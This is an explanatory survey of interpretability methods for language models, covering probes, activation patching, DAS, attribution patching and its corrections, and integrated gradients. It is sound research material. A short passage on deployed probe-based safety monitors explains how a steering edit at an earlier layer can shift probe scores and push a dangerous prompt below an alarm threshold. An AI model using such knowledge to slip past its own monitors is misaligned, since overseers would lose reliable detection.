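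Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, read one fixed layer from the middle of the model. Kramár and colleagues focused on other design choices, such as how to combine scores across tokens, and trained each design from 100 random starting points. Their main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Their work informed probes that Google has deployed.

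Other developers fix the layer before seeing any results. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, reads layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of each request, and that layer was chosen without using calibration or test results. This matters because the model has 28 layers, and the highest of 28 noisy test scores will usually overstate how good the corresponding layer is.

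Dimofte and colleagues tried to choose a layer without training probes. They multiply each activation by the average Jacobian between its layer and the last one, convert the result into token probabilities, and add up the probabilities of words related to the property, such as "left" and "up". For GPT-OSS-20B, this total peaked at layer 15, which is close to the best layer, but they acknowledge that the method is not clearly better than picking the middle layer. It was more useful for choosing tokens. Probes were 12 to 16 percentage points more accurate at the highest-scoring tokens than at random ones, regardless of layer, so searching over token positions may help more than searching over layers.

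### Information that is readable but unused

A probe can find information that no later layer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects. The model divides an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and takes its answer from an added classification token. In the last layers, probes could read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations didn't change the answer. By then, few or no attention steps remained to carry information from the patches to the classification token.

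The middle layers showed the opposite pattern. Probes recovered the count poorly from the object patches, but moving one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang checked 20 image pairs on a single model, so the exact layers may differ in other networks.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features that make up a truthfulness probe with those that affect the model's answers. They broke the direction of a probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B into SAE features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating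 features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

Deleting a probe's direction without harming the model doesn't show that the model had no use for the information. Jiang explains why. Suppose the network stores a value y twice, as the pair (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy, and the later layers might too. In Jiang's experiments, newly fitted probes recovered the original accuracy in nearly every case.

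A stricter test fits a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats until no linear probe works. On two of Jiang's three tasks, deleting one direction removed at most 4.9% of the model's accuracy above chance. Deleting the whole set removed 78 to 98% in nine out of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random sets of the same size removed less than 4%. The test adds serial steps within a single layer, because each fit has to wait for the previous deletion. Jiang allowed up to 100 rounds in small models and 256 in pretrained ones. Only 4 of 16 pretrained cases reached chance level within that limit, which ruled out running the test at every layer.

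The simpler, single-direction test takes little enough compute to run at every layer, and it shows that the layer where the probe does best can be far from the layer where deleting the probe's direction does the most damage. In Pythia-410M, a 24-layer language model that Jiang fine-tuned on the bracket task, these were layers 22 and 9. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, they were layers 11 and 7. The size of the damage varied widely between random seeds (30 percentage points, plus or minus 19, in the smaller model), but in every pretrained model the damage peaked at an earlier layer than the probe's performance.

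These results weaken the case for using probe accuracy to shortlist layers for later interventions, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) says researchers often do. In Pythia-410M, a shortlist around layer 22 would miss layer 9. Researchers use such shortlists because a probe sweep takes less compute than an intervention sweep, according to *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026). That study compared two models that handle both text and images, each with an informative probe at its key layer. Intervening along one direction at that layer had a selective effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B and no significant effect in BAGEL.

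### Probes after an earlier layer has changed

A probe learns from the activations of one particular network. Suppose a developer fits a probe with weights w at layer 9 and later adds a steering vector αv at layer 3. The residual stream carries the vector forward, so the probe's score changes by

α(w·v) + w·(the resulting changes in the outputs of the layers in between).

If w·v is 0.5 and α is 4, the first term alone adds 2 to the score. A harmless prompt that used to score −1 would now score 1 and set off an alarm with a threshold of 0, unless the later layers compensated. Similarly, a negative shift could push a dangerous prompt's score below the threshold.

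Indirect evidence suggests that this risk is real. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces probe scores back through a network and finds that two features in the first layer carry most of the signal that explains a toxicity probe's score. An edit that disturbed them could therefore affect probes at much later layers. Tiwari and colleagues found that ablating the features that mattered only to the probe shifted its reading by 24%. Ablating the shared features shifted it by only 5% but changed far more answers. A probe's reading can therefore move substantially while behaviour stays much the same. However, they ablated features at the probe's own layer. Khatri warns that probes can degrade when a developer releases a new version of a model, but does not measure by how much. None of these studies changes an early layer and then tests an old probe at a later one.

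Refitting the probes after a change is straightforward. A change at layer 3 of a 32-layer model leaves the saved activations of layers 0 to 2 valid but makes those of layers 3 to 31 out of date. One new pass replaces these 29 sets of activations, and their probes can train in parallel as before. Several changes made together also need only one pass, but a developer who wants working probes after every change has to refit them each time.

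### Searching with interventions

To find where a network uses a piece of information, researchers can intervene at every layer instead of reading its activations. They start with a hypothesis about the steps the model takes to reach its answer. Mueller and colleagues give the example of addition. If a model carries the one as people do at school, it must represent somewhere that 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 does not. Putting the "no carry" value from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of swaps that produce the answer the hypothesis predicts.

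The simplest swap replaces the whole activation vector at one layer and token, which is ordinary activation patching. However, the vector holds other information too, and all of it moves along with the carry. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for a small set of directions that hold only the variable of interest. If the columns of a matrix U are those directions, perpendicular to each other and of length 1, the swap is

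h' = h_base + UUᵀ(h_other − h_base).

The swap changes only the part of the vector that lies along the directions in U. U starts out random, and training adjusts it so that the model's answers after the swap match the predictions more often.

DAS takes more compute than probing because it measures success at the model's output. Training a probe requires no computation past the probe's own layer, but every update of U needs a forward pass through all the later layers and a backward pass to the point of the swap. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, one update on one example at each of 32 layers takes 3 × 528 = 1,584 layer computations, the equivalent of 49.5 forward passes. Repeating this for a thousand examples takes the equivalent of 49,500 forward passes, while probing the same examples takes 1,000.

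DAS also needs a separate training run for every layer and token position. Searching every position in a 100-token prompt in a 32-layer model would take 3,200 runs for each variable. These runs are independent, so a laboratory with enough GPUs can do them in parallel, but the updates within each run have to happen in sequence. Mueller and colleagues kept the search small by testing only a few hand-picked positions.

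### Causal variables in the MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues released MIB in April 2025. One of its tracks ranks methods for finding circuits, and the other tests how well DAS and other methods locate variables like the carry. For the multiple-choice tasks, the team assumes that a model first works out the position of the right option and then retrieves the answer. Three of the methods compared with DAS learn a mask that selects which items in a ready-made set to swap. The items can be neurons (the individual numbers in the vector), principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or SAE features.

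The table gives the scores in percent for Gemma-2 2B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The averages are over all layers.

| Method | Answer, average | Answer, best layer | Position, average | Position, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 | 76 | 88 |
| Mask over neurons | 82 | 99 | 63 | 80 |
| Mask over principal components | 78 | 98 | 64 | 81 |
| Mask over SAE features | 70 | 89 | 54 | 70 |
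| Whole-vector swap | 63 | 100 | 43 | 74 |

For the answer variable, the whole-vector swap has the lowest average across layers but the highest peak. It works perfectly at its best layer, presumably because the vector there holds the answer and little else that matters. At other layers, the vector mixes the answer with its position, and swapping both gives the wrong result. DAS can separate the two, so its average is only 6 points below its peak, compared with 37 points for the whole-vector swap.

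Which method better justifies its compute depends on the variable. A researcher who only wants to locate the final answer in Gemma-2 can swap whole vectors at every layer, which needs no training and takes 13.5 forward passes per example and position in this 26-layer model. The position variable is harder to isolate, and DAS beats the whole-vector swap on it by 88 to 74, even when each method is tested at its best layer. Either way, testing a single layer chosen in advance would be risky, especially with the whole-vector swap. The averages also slightly overstate every method's performance, because Mueller and colleagues kept the best-scoring token position at each layer.

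SAE features generally did no better than neurons. With the same masking procedure, neurons averaged 82% on the answer and SAE features 70%, and Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar gap (85% against 74%). Where SAE features did better, the margin was small, such as 64% against 63% when the variable was the continent of a city. The SAE dictionaries were public ones trained to reproduce activations in general, which may put them at a disadvantage against neurons on any one task. DAS had the advantage of learning its directions from the task itself. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a ready-made dictionary spares researchers the search for a variable.

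No method found the carry. Scores for Gemma-2 were at chance, and DAS averaged 52% on Llama 3.1, with 66% at the best layer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not use a carry at all, or may represent it in a way that no set of linear directions can capture. A failed search doesn't show which explanation is right, however many layers it covers.

For the Mary and John task, they skipped the search over layers and looked only in the four name-suppressing heads that Wang and colleagues found in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small. DAS again did best, with a mean squared error of 1.93 for the position of the repeated name, compared with 2.26 for swapping whole head outputs.

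High scores at many layers have the same weakness as flat probe curves. Once a model has computed the answer, the residual stream carries it through later layers, and a swap can succeed at each of them. The benchmark makes each swap at a single layer, except in the Mary and John task, where the four heads lie in two layers. It therefore gives little information about how alignments found separately at different layers would behave together. A successful swap also may not reveal how the model usually computes the answer. Jiang cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who found that changing a subspace can alter the output through a normally dormant pathway.

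## Gradient estimates tested against exact patching

Patching every site exactly becomes impractical when the sites are small, because there are so many and each needs its own run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of faster methods, gives the example of Chinchilla 70B, one of the company's language models. The model has roughly 2.6 million MLP neurons, and each produces a separate activation at every token, so a prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion neuron sites. At a thousand runs per second, patching them all for one pair of prompts would take about a month, or half that if results from earlier layers were reused, and researchers usually want an average over many pairs.

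### One gradient for every site

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from gradients. Suppose a site has activation a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one. Let M(a) be the output score, such as the logit difference, as a function of that one activation. Putting the corrupted activation into the clean run changes the score by exactly M(a′) − M(a). A Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

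M(a′) = M(a) + (a′ − a)·∇M(a) + terms in higher powers of (a′ − a).

Dropping the higher powers leaves the estimate:

effect ≈ (a′ − a)·∇M(a).

One forward pass on the clean prompt gives the activation a at every site, and one on the corrupted prompt gives a′. A single backward pass then gives the gradient ∇M(a) at every site. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the procedure takes about as much compute as four forward passes. The two prompts can share a batch, so only about two passes have to run in sequence, one forward and one backward. Neither figure depends on the number of sites. For Chinchilla, the remaining work is a subtraction and a multiplication per neuron, and the two sets of activations take about 11 gigabytes of storage.

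The estimate is exact if everything after the site is linear. Otherwise it can be wrong, as in the two-layer network, where it predicted a drop of 4 instead of 3 because of the second layer's threshold.

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching for language models in 2022, and researchers who prune networks had used similar expansions since at least 2016. Two studies then tested it systematically, one on the connections between components and the other, by Kramár's team, on the components themselves.

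### Scoring connections all at once

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) presents edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of corrupting each edge, a connection that carries one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has more than ten thousand edges, and the method scores them all with two forward passes and one backward pass. It keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. The paper compares this method with ACDC, a greedy search that removes one edge at a time.

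The comparison used three tasks for which researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand: the Mary and John task, choosing a later year than the one in the prompt, and completing the documentation of a Python function. At each possible cutoff, Syed and colleagues counted how many edges of the known circuit a method recovered and how many other edges it included. Edge attribution patching did best on two tasks. ACDC did best on the third when it measured damage by KL divergence, the distance between the model's original and altered output probabilities.

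The gradient estimates were poor on the Python task, where they explained 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large. They could still beat a search based on exact patches because the test scored methods on agreement with human-made circuits, and a ranking can put the right edges near the top even when their scores are wrong. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits are imperfect, so the result supports using gradients to shortlist edges more than it supports using them to measure effects.

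Edge attribution patching also fails with KL divergence, at least in this form. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum on the clean run. The gradient there is zero, which gives every edge a score of zero. Using the logit difference avoids this problem.

Running ACDC on only the edges that survived the gradient ranking gave better circuits than the ranking alone. It also requires fewer sequential tests than running ACDC on every edge.

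### The ranking test on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues checked gradient estimates against exact patches in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They studied two kinds of site, neurons and the parts of attention heads. A head compares a token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and uses the weights to average the value vectors. Each head's query, key, value and output at each token counted as separate sites.

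Their test resembles what a researcher would do in practice. They rank the sites by estimated effect, patch them exactly in that order, and count the forward passes needed to find the K sites with the largest true effects. A perfect ranking would need K passes. The count includes the passes used to make the estimates.

They compared attribution patching with several methods that reduce the number of exact patches needed. One patches many random subsets of sites and, for each site, compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't. Another patches fixed blocks of sites, then searches within the blocks with the largest effects. Both depend on the effects of different sites being roughly additive. Attribution patching found the most important sites with less computation than any of the alternatives. It worked on a prompt about the country of a city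 and on one of the Mary and John type, and it was only somewhat less effective when the clean and corrupted prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

A site whose effect is underestimated can rank so low that nobody ever patches it, while an overestimate wastes only one patch. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for sites with large true effects but low ranks, and found two common causes of underestimation.

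### Saturated attention

The softmax function turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If only one key's score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a key's score puts it at 6 on this curve, where its weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. A patch that lowers the score by 8 reduces the weight to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The gradient predicts a drop of 0.02, which is 44 times too small.

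The repair recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. For a query, it computes the attention weights from the corrupted query and the clean keys, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient of the output with respect to them.

Keys are harder because one key can affect the weights at every later token. Recomputing all the weights separately for each key would take on the order of T³ operations for a prompt of T tokens. However, changing one key leaves the other keys' weights in the same proportions to each other, so a single number per key and query determines the new weights, which reduces the count to the order of T². The repair for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

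Recomputing the softmax also adds no serial steps from layer to layer, because the queries and keys are already stored from the clean and corrupted runs and a program can process every layer at the same time. On the city prompt in Pythia-12B, this repair accounted for most of the improvement in ranking attention sites.

### Effects that cancel

Suppose a site's direct effect on the output is 1.00 and its indirect effect, through later layers, is −0.98, for a total of 0.02. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 2%, giving −0.9996, the estimated total is 0.0004, one-fiftieth of the true value.

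GradDrop fixes this problem by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, dividing by one less than the number of layers because one pass blocks the site's own layer. Suppose the model has 32 layers and the whole indirect effect in the example runs through layer 20. Blocking layer 20 gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the site's own layer gives 0, and each of the other 30 passes gives 0.0004. The corrected average is (1.00 + 30 × 0.0004)/31, or about 0.033. This is too high, but close enough to the true 0.02 for the site to rank sensibly.

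GradDrop is the only part of the method whose number of passes grows with depth. It needs L backward passes for L layers, which for 32 layers take about as much compute as 64 forward passes. Blocking a layer doesn't change the gradients in the layers after it, so reusing those gradients reduces the total to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 backward passes, or 16.5 for 32 layers. The passes all start from the same stored forward pass and don't depend on each other's results, so with enough memory they can run in parallel in about the time of one.

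Limited evidence suggests that cancellation causes these misses. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons in Pythia-12B on the city prompt. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if an indirect effect cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

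Kramár and colleagues call the version with both repairs AtP* and recommend it for single prompt pairs. GradDrop helps less when a researcher averages over many pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. For such averages, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention sites and plain attribution patching for neurons. They suggest exact patching for whole layers, because the larger changes are likely to be less linear and there are fewer sites to test.

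### Relevance patching

Later methods are meant to make the backward pass more accurate. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's output by distributing it backwards over the parts that produced it. RelP still requires two forward passes and one backward pass.

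The coefficients treat some quantities in the later layers as constants. One is the factor by which layer normalisation divides the residual stream. Another comes from the MLP's activation function. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input x by a number Φ(x) between 0 and 1. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps Φ(x) at its clean value, whereas an ordinary gradient also includes the rate at which Φ(x) changes.

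RelP treats Φ(x) as constant, which can help it detect effects that the gradient misses where GELU is flat. At x = −0.75, the slope of GELU is almost zero, but Φ(x) is 0.227. If a patch raises x to 1, the output rises by 1.01. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.001 and RelP predicts 0.40. RelP's estimate is still far too low because Φ(x) rises to 0.84.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested eight models on 100 pairs of Mary and John prompts. They measured the correlation between estimated and exact effects, where 1 means the two are perfectly proportional. The table shows results for five of the models, with the ordinary gradient first and RelP second.

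| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP improved on the gradient most for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Both are whole vectors, where Kramár and colleagues expected gradients to be least reliable. There are also few enough of these sites that exact patching is often practical. GPT-2 large has 36 layers, so a 15-token prompt has 540 MLP outputs to patch.

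RelP did worst on Qwen2 7B, the largest of the eight models, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.62. One large model isn't enough to tell whether size is the cause. Attention is a possible weak point. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for it and differentiated the softmax in the usual way, so saturated attention in a later layer can still distort the estimate for an earlier site.

On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP also found circuits of SAE features that were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which took ten steps.

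### Curvature in the later layers

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the errors. If δ = a′ − a is the change made by the patch, the largest term that attribution patching drops is

½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score with respect to the activation. It measures how the slope changes as the patch takes effect, and it depends on every layer after the site.

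An accurate correction to the gradient estimates has to pass through the later layers. Using only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function needs no extra pass, but Zhang and Wang found that it produced errors above 750%, far worse than leaving the estimates uncorrected. The curvature of the whole remaining network was 2 to 66 times larger than the neuron's own and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04).

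They compute the missing term with a second backward pass. If the patch is too large for one correction, they divide it into K steps and correct each step separately. All the steps can run in one batch instead of in sequence, because they lie on a straight line between two known activations. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

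| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B, recalling facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On Pythia-410M, one step overshot and more than doubled the error. More steps fixed the overshoot but left the error near 18%. Integrated gradients also stayed near 18%, even with 35 steps. Averaging the gradient over enough points along the path should converge to the exact effect, so part of the measured error probably comes from something other than curvature.

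The correction is also hard to justify because it takes one forward and two backward passes for each component, while an exact patch takes one forward pass and has no error. Zhang and Wang propose saving computation by correcting only the components that a reliability score flags as doubtful. But the score is the curvature term divided by the original estimate, so calculating it already requires the computation for a one-step correction. Their results are more useful for explaining the errors than for replacing exact patches.

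### Spectral Circuit Analysis

Attribution patching and RelP both need a corrupted prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, published in November, rank components without one. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations:

1. Write 100 examples of a task, each in five different wordings. Compute the gradient for each prompt and average over the wordings, so that effects of phrasing tend to cancel.
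2. Separate the gradients by layer, and within each layer by attention and MLP. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so this makes 24 blocks.
3. In each block, use singular value decomposition to find the main directions shared by the 100 averaged gradients. Keep the fewest directions that account for 95% of their squared size.
4. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, and multiply this by how consistently the block's gradients point the same way.

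Once the gradients are stored, the blocks don't depend on each other, so step 3 can run for all layers at once. Computing the gradients still takes ordinary backward passes, 500 in this case. A run on GPT-2 small takes 1.5 to 3 minutes.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. The averaged gradients take four bytes for each weight and example, or about 34 gigabytes for the 84 million weights the method analyses in GPT-2 small. At the same settings, seven billion weights would need 2.8 terabytes. The tests so far cover only GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

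On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, the ten heads that Spectral Circuit Analysis ranked highest all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. A version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did equally well. Over the whole ranking, Spectral Circuit Analysis had an average precision of 0.694, below the 0.86 to 0.89 of the edge attribution methods but above the roughly 0.18 of a random order. In a repeat with three random seeds, its mean average precision was 0.66, and about 93% of its top ten heads were in the circuit.

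The heads that the gradient estimate missed tended to be those that detect the repeated name. It ranked the heads that copy the answer to the output much higher, so anyone relying on it would understand the later part of the mechanism better than the earlier part.

*Beyond Patching* tests the new method on twelve tasks. A good ranking should put the heads that matter most first, so that patching a few of them removes most of the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, the new method performed close to edge attribution on nine tasks. On the other three, it needed 20 to 40 heads to reach a level that the best edge methods reached with 5 to 15. In Pythia-160M, it was close on only six tasks. Two of the other six were uninformative because every method, including random ordering, produced scores outside the normal range.

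The scores describe how sensitive the task is to small changes in the weights while the later layers stay fixed. They don't predict what a particular patch would do, and because the method analyzes each block separately, it can't show that a head in layer 3 matters only because of a head in layer 9. The method's main advantage is that it works when a matching corrupted prompt is hard to write, and the paper suggests using it to choose targets for patching.

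### Estimating first and verifying the top candidates

None of these estimates is accurate enough to replace exact patching, but they don't have to be if a researcher uses them only to decide what to patch. Kramár and colleagues recommend this procedure:

1. Estimate the effect of every site with attribution patching, adding the repairs where they are likely to help.
2. Patch the highest-ranked sites exactly.
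3. If missing an important site would matter, patch random subsets of the remaining sites to test whether any large effect is left.

For the Chinchilla prompt, verifying the top 1,000 neurons takes 1,000 forward passes instead of 2.7 billion. These patches are independent, so they can run in parallel.

The third step gives a statistical upper limit on the effects that the ranking may have missed. For each remaining site, it compares the subsets that include the site with those that don't, and calculates how large the site's effect could be given the results. More samples tighten the limit. The method assumes that effects are mostly additive. If they interact, the estimate for a site is off by the sum of its interactions with other sites, multiplied by the probability that a random subset includes any given site. Smaller subsets therefore reduce the bias, but each run tests fewer sites.

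*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) also uses exact patches to correct the gradient estimates at unpatched sites. Each exact patch reveals the error in the estimate at its site, and on a single prompt many sites have errors in the same direction. The method, GUIDED-AP, uses part of the budget to patch a sample of sites with large, medium and small estimates, then adds the median error in the sample to every unchecked estimate. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, it adds 0.02, and the one extreme error has no influence. It uses the rest of the budget to patch the sites with the largest estimates, as in ordinary verification.

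With 256 exact patches per layer on the neurons of Gemma-2 9B, using some of the patches on a sample gave an average error 17 to 26% lower than using them all on the largest estimates, with the same running time. The gain is modest and depends on the estimates' errors sharing a sign. If those errors scatter evenly around zero, the sample uses up patches that could have verified more of the top sites.

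The gain is larger when a researcher studies many prompts of the same kind, because the gradient estimate for a given head tends to be wrong in the same way each time. Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured these errors for attention heads in two Qwen models on a set of calibration prompts, then used them to correct the average estimated effects on new prompts. On a fact-recall task, this reduced the error of the averages by 75 to 79% without any exact patching on the new prompts. They project that the calibration will save more computation than it uses within a few thousand prompts.

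They also point out that a large effect does not imply a large error, so it isn't always best to use exact patches on the top-ranked sites. In a small example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Verifying the largest estimates still makes sense for finding the most important sites, but anyone who needs accurate values for all sites may do better to look for the few components with the largest errors.

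Verification establishes the effect of each site on its own, but not the effect of patching all the verified sites together. Zhang, Zheng and Wang warn that accurate individual effects do not guarantee a faithful circuit. In the expansion that Zhang and Wang use, patching two sites i and j together adds an interaction term, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which no single-site test can measure. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, before counting token positions or interactions among three or more heads.

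## Integrated gradients on circuits in benchmark tests

Attribution patching can miss an effect because it uses the gradient only at the clean run, where that gradient may be close to zero. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean runs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applied this idea to circuits in a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

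### From one gradient to an average

Let a be a clean activation, a′ the corrupted one and M the output score, as before. The straight line between the two activations is a(α) = a′ + α(a − a′), where α runs from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean). By the chain rule, the score changes along this line at the rate (a − a′)·∇M(a(α)). Adding up the changes over the whole line and reversing the sign gives the effect of corrupting the activation:

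M(a′) − M(a) = (a′ − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a(α)) dα.

This formula is exact. It differs from attribution patching only in using the average gradient along the line instead of the gradient at its clean end. In practice, the mean of m gradients, taken at α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, approximates the integral.

In the two-layer network, setting the first layer's output to 0 moves h(1) from 3 to 1. The final value has a slope of 2 while h(1) is above 2 and 1 below that. The average slope between 3 and 1 is 1.5, so the predicted change is −2 × 1.5 = −3, which is correct. Attribution patching predicted −4. With five steps, the gradients are taken at h(1) = 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0, their mean is 1.6, and the prediction is −3.2.

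For an edge from component u to a later component v, let z_u and z′_u be the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts. The score is

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ g_v(k/m), for k = 1 to m,

where g_v(k/m) is the gradient of the output score with respect to the input of v at step k. With m = 1, this is ordinary edge attribution patching.

The input to v is the sum of all earlier outputs, so one gradient at v covers every edge that leads into it. This saves more computation in deeper models, because the number of edges grows faster than the number of components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. A model with twice as many layers of the same size would have 134,245. Patching every edge exactly would take about eight times as much computation in the larger model, because it has about four times as many edges and each pass goes through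 twice as many layers.

### Blending the inputs or the activations

The formula does not specify what to interpolate when a network has many layers. Hanna and colleagues interpolate between the two prompts' token vectors at the network's input. Step k runs the network on a mixture that gives weight k/m to the clean prompt and the remaining weight to the corrupted one. Every layer computes its activations from that mixture, and one backward pass then gives the gradients at all layers. The method needs m forward and m backward passes regardless of the model's depth, plus one forward pass to get the corrupted activations.

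However, the exact formula no longer applies to edges inside the network. As the input moves in a straight line, an activation at layer 20 may follow a curve, and every other activation changes too. Multiplying the activation's total change by the average gradient therefore gives only an approximate score.

Marks and colleagues (2024) blend activations instead of inputs, in circuits whose nodes are SAE features. Their version replaces the output of one sublayer, such as the MLP in layer 5, with a mixture of its clean and corrupted values, then recomputes the later layers. It does m such runs before moving to the next sublayer. With enough steps, the scores of all components in a sublayer add up to the true effect of patching that whole sublayer, which the input version does not guarantee.

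For a model with 32 layers and m = 5, the activation version needs roughly 5 × 32 = 160 passes, and the input version needs 5. Treating attention and MLP as separate sublayers doubles the 160, and reusing the unchanged earlier layers roughly halves the result. As with exact patching, the passes are independent, so they can share a batch if memory allows.

### Why all the layers cannot share one run

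Blending every sublayer in the same run would save those passes but would miss part of the effect of earlier layers, because a sublayer fixed at a stored mixture no longer responds to anything before it. If the second layer of the two-layer network has a fixed output, removing the first layer's output lowers the final value by 2 instead of 3, which leaves out the part of the effect that passes through the second layer.

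AutoCircuit, a software library by Miller and colleagues (2024), contains a shortcut that avoids the complete block, so later layers can still respond to changes in earlier ones. It mixes each component's corrupted output with its *current* output, computed from the altered layers before it. However, the effect of the mixing compounds from layer to layer.

The error compounds in a chain of 32 layers that each pass on their input unchanged. If the clean value is 1 and the corrupted value is 0, every layer should have the value 0.9 at a blend of 0.9. The first layer does, but the second receives 0.9 and mixes it with the corrupted value again, which gives 0.81. The value falls to 0.19 by layer 16 and to 0.9³², or about 0.03, by layer 32, so a run meant to be nearly clean ends up almost entirely corrupted.

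The gradients shrink in the same way. Corrupting any one layer of this chain changes the output by 1, so all 32 layers should get the same score. With five steps, the shortcut gives the last layer a score of 1, the one before it 0.6 and the first layer 0.2, so it would rank equally important layers by depth.

The chain is an extreme case because it has no residual stream. In a transformer, the stream carries each output past the later components at full strength, and only effects that pass through those components shrink. If the slopes are constant, averaging over five steps multiplies an effect by 0.6 when it passes through one blended component and by 0.44 when it passes through two. The mechanism for the Mary and John task has several stages in sequence, so the effects of its early heads would shrink the most.

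Hanna and colleagues compared the three versions on GPT-2 small. Across six tasks, the input version did about as well as the slower activation version, and it did better than the all-at-once shortcut on every task except Mary and John. They also tested a much simpler baseline that averages two gradients, one at the clean prompt and one at the corrupted prompt. The five-step input version beat this baseline only on subject–verb agreement.

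The baseline takes two forward and two backward passes at any depth. In the two-layer network it gives exactly −3, but only because the threshold lies halfway between 1 and 3. On these tasks, most of the benefit of integrated gradients may come simply from including the gradient at the corrupted end.

### Faithfulness on GPT-2

The main experiments compare EAP-IG with plain edge attribution patching and with exact patching of every edge. For each method, Hanna and colleagues built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and went up to 2,000 if none of those was faithful. They started at the output and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge that led into the circuit so far. This selection is sequential, but it uses stored scores and needs no further runs of the model.

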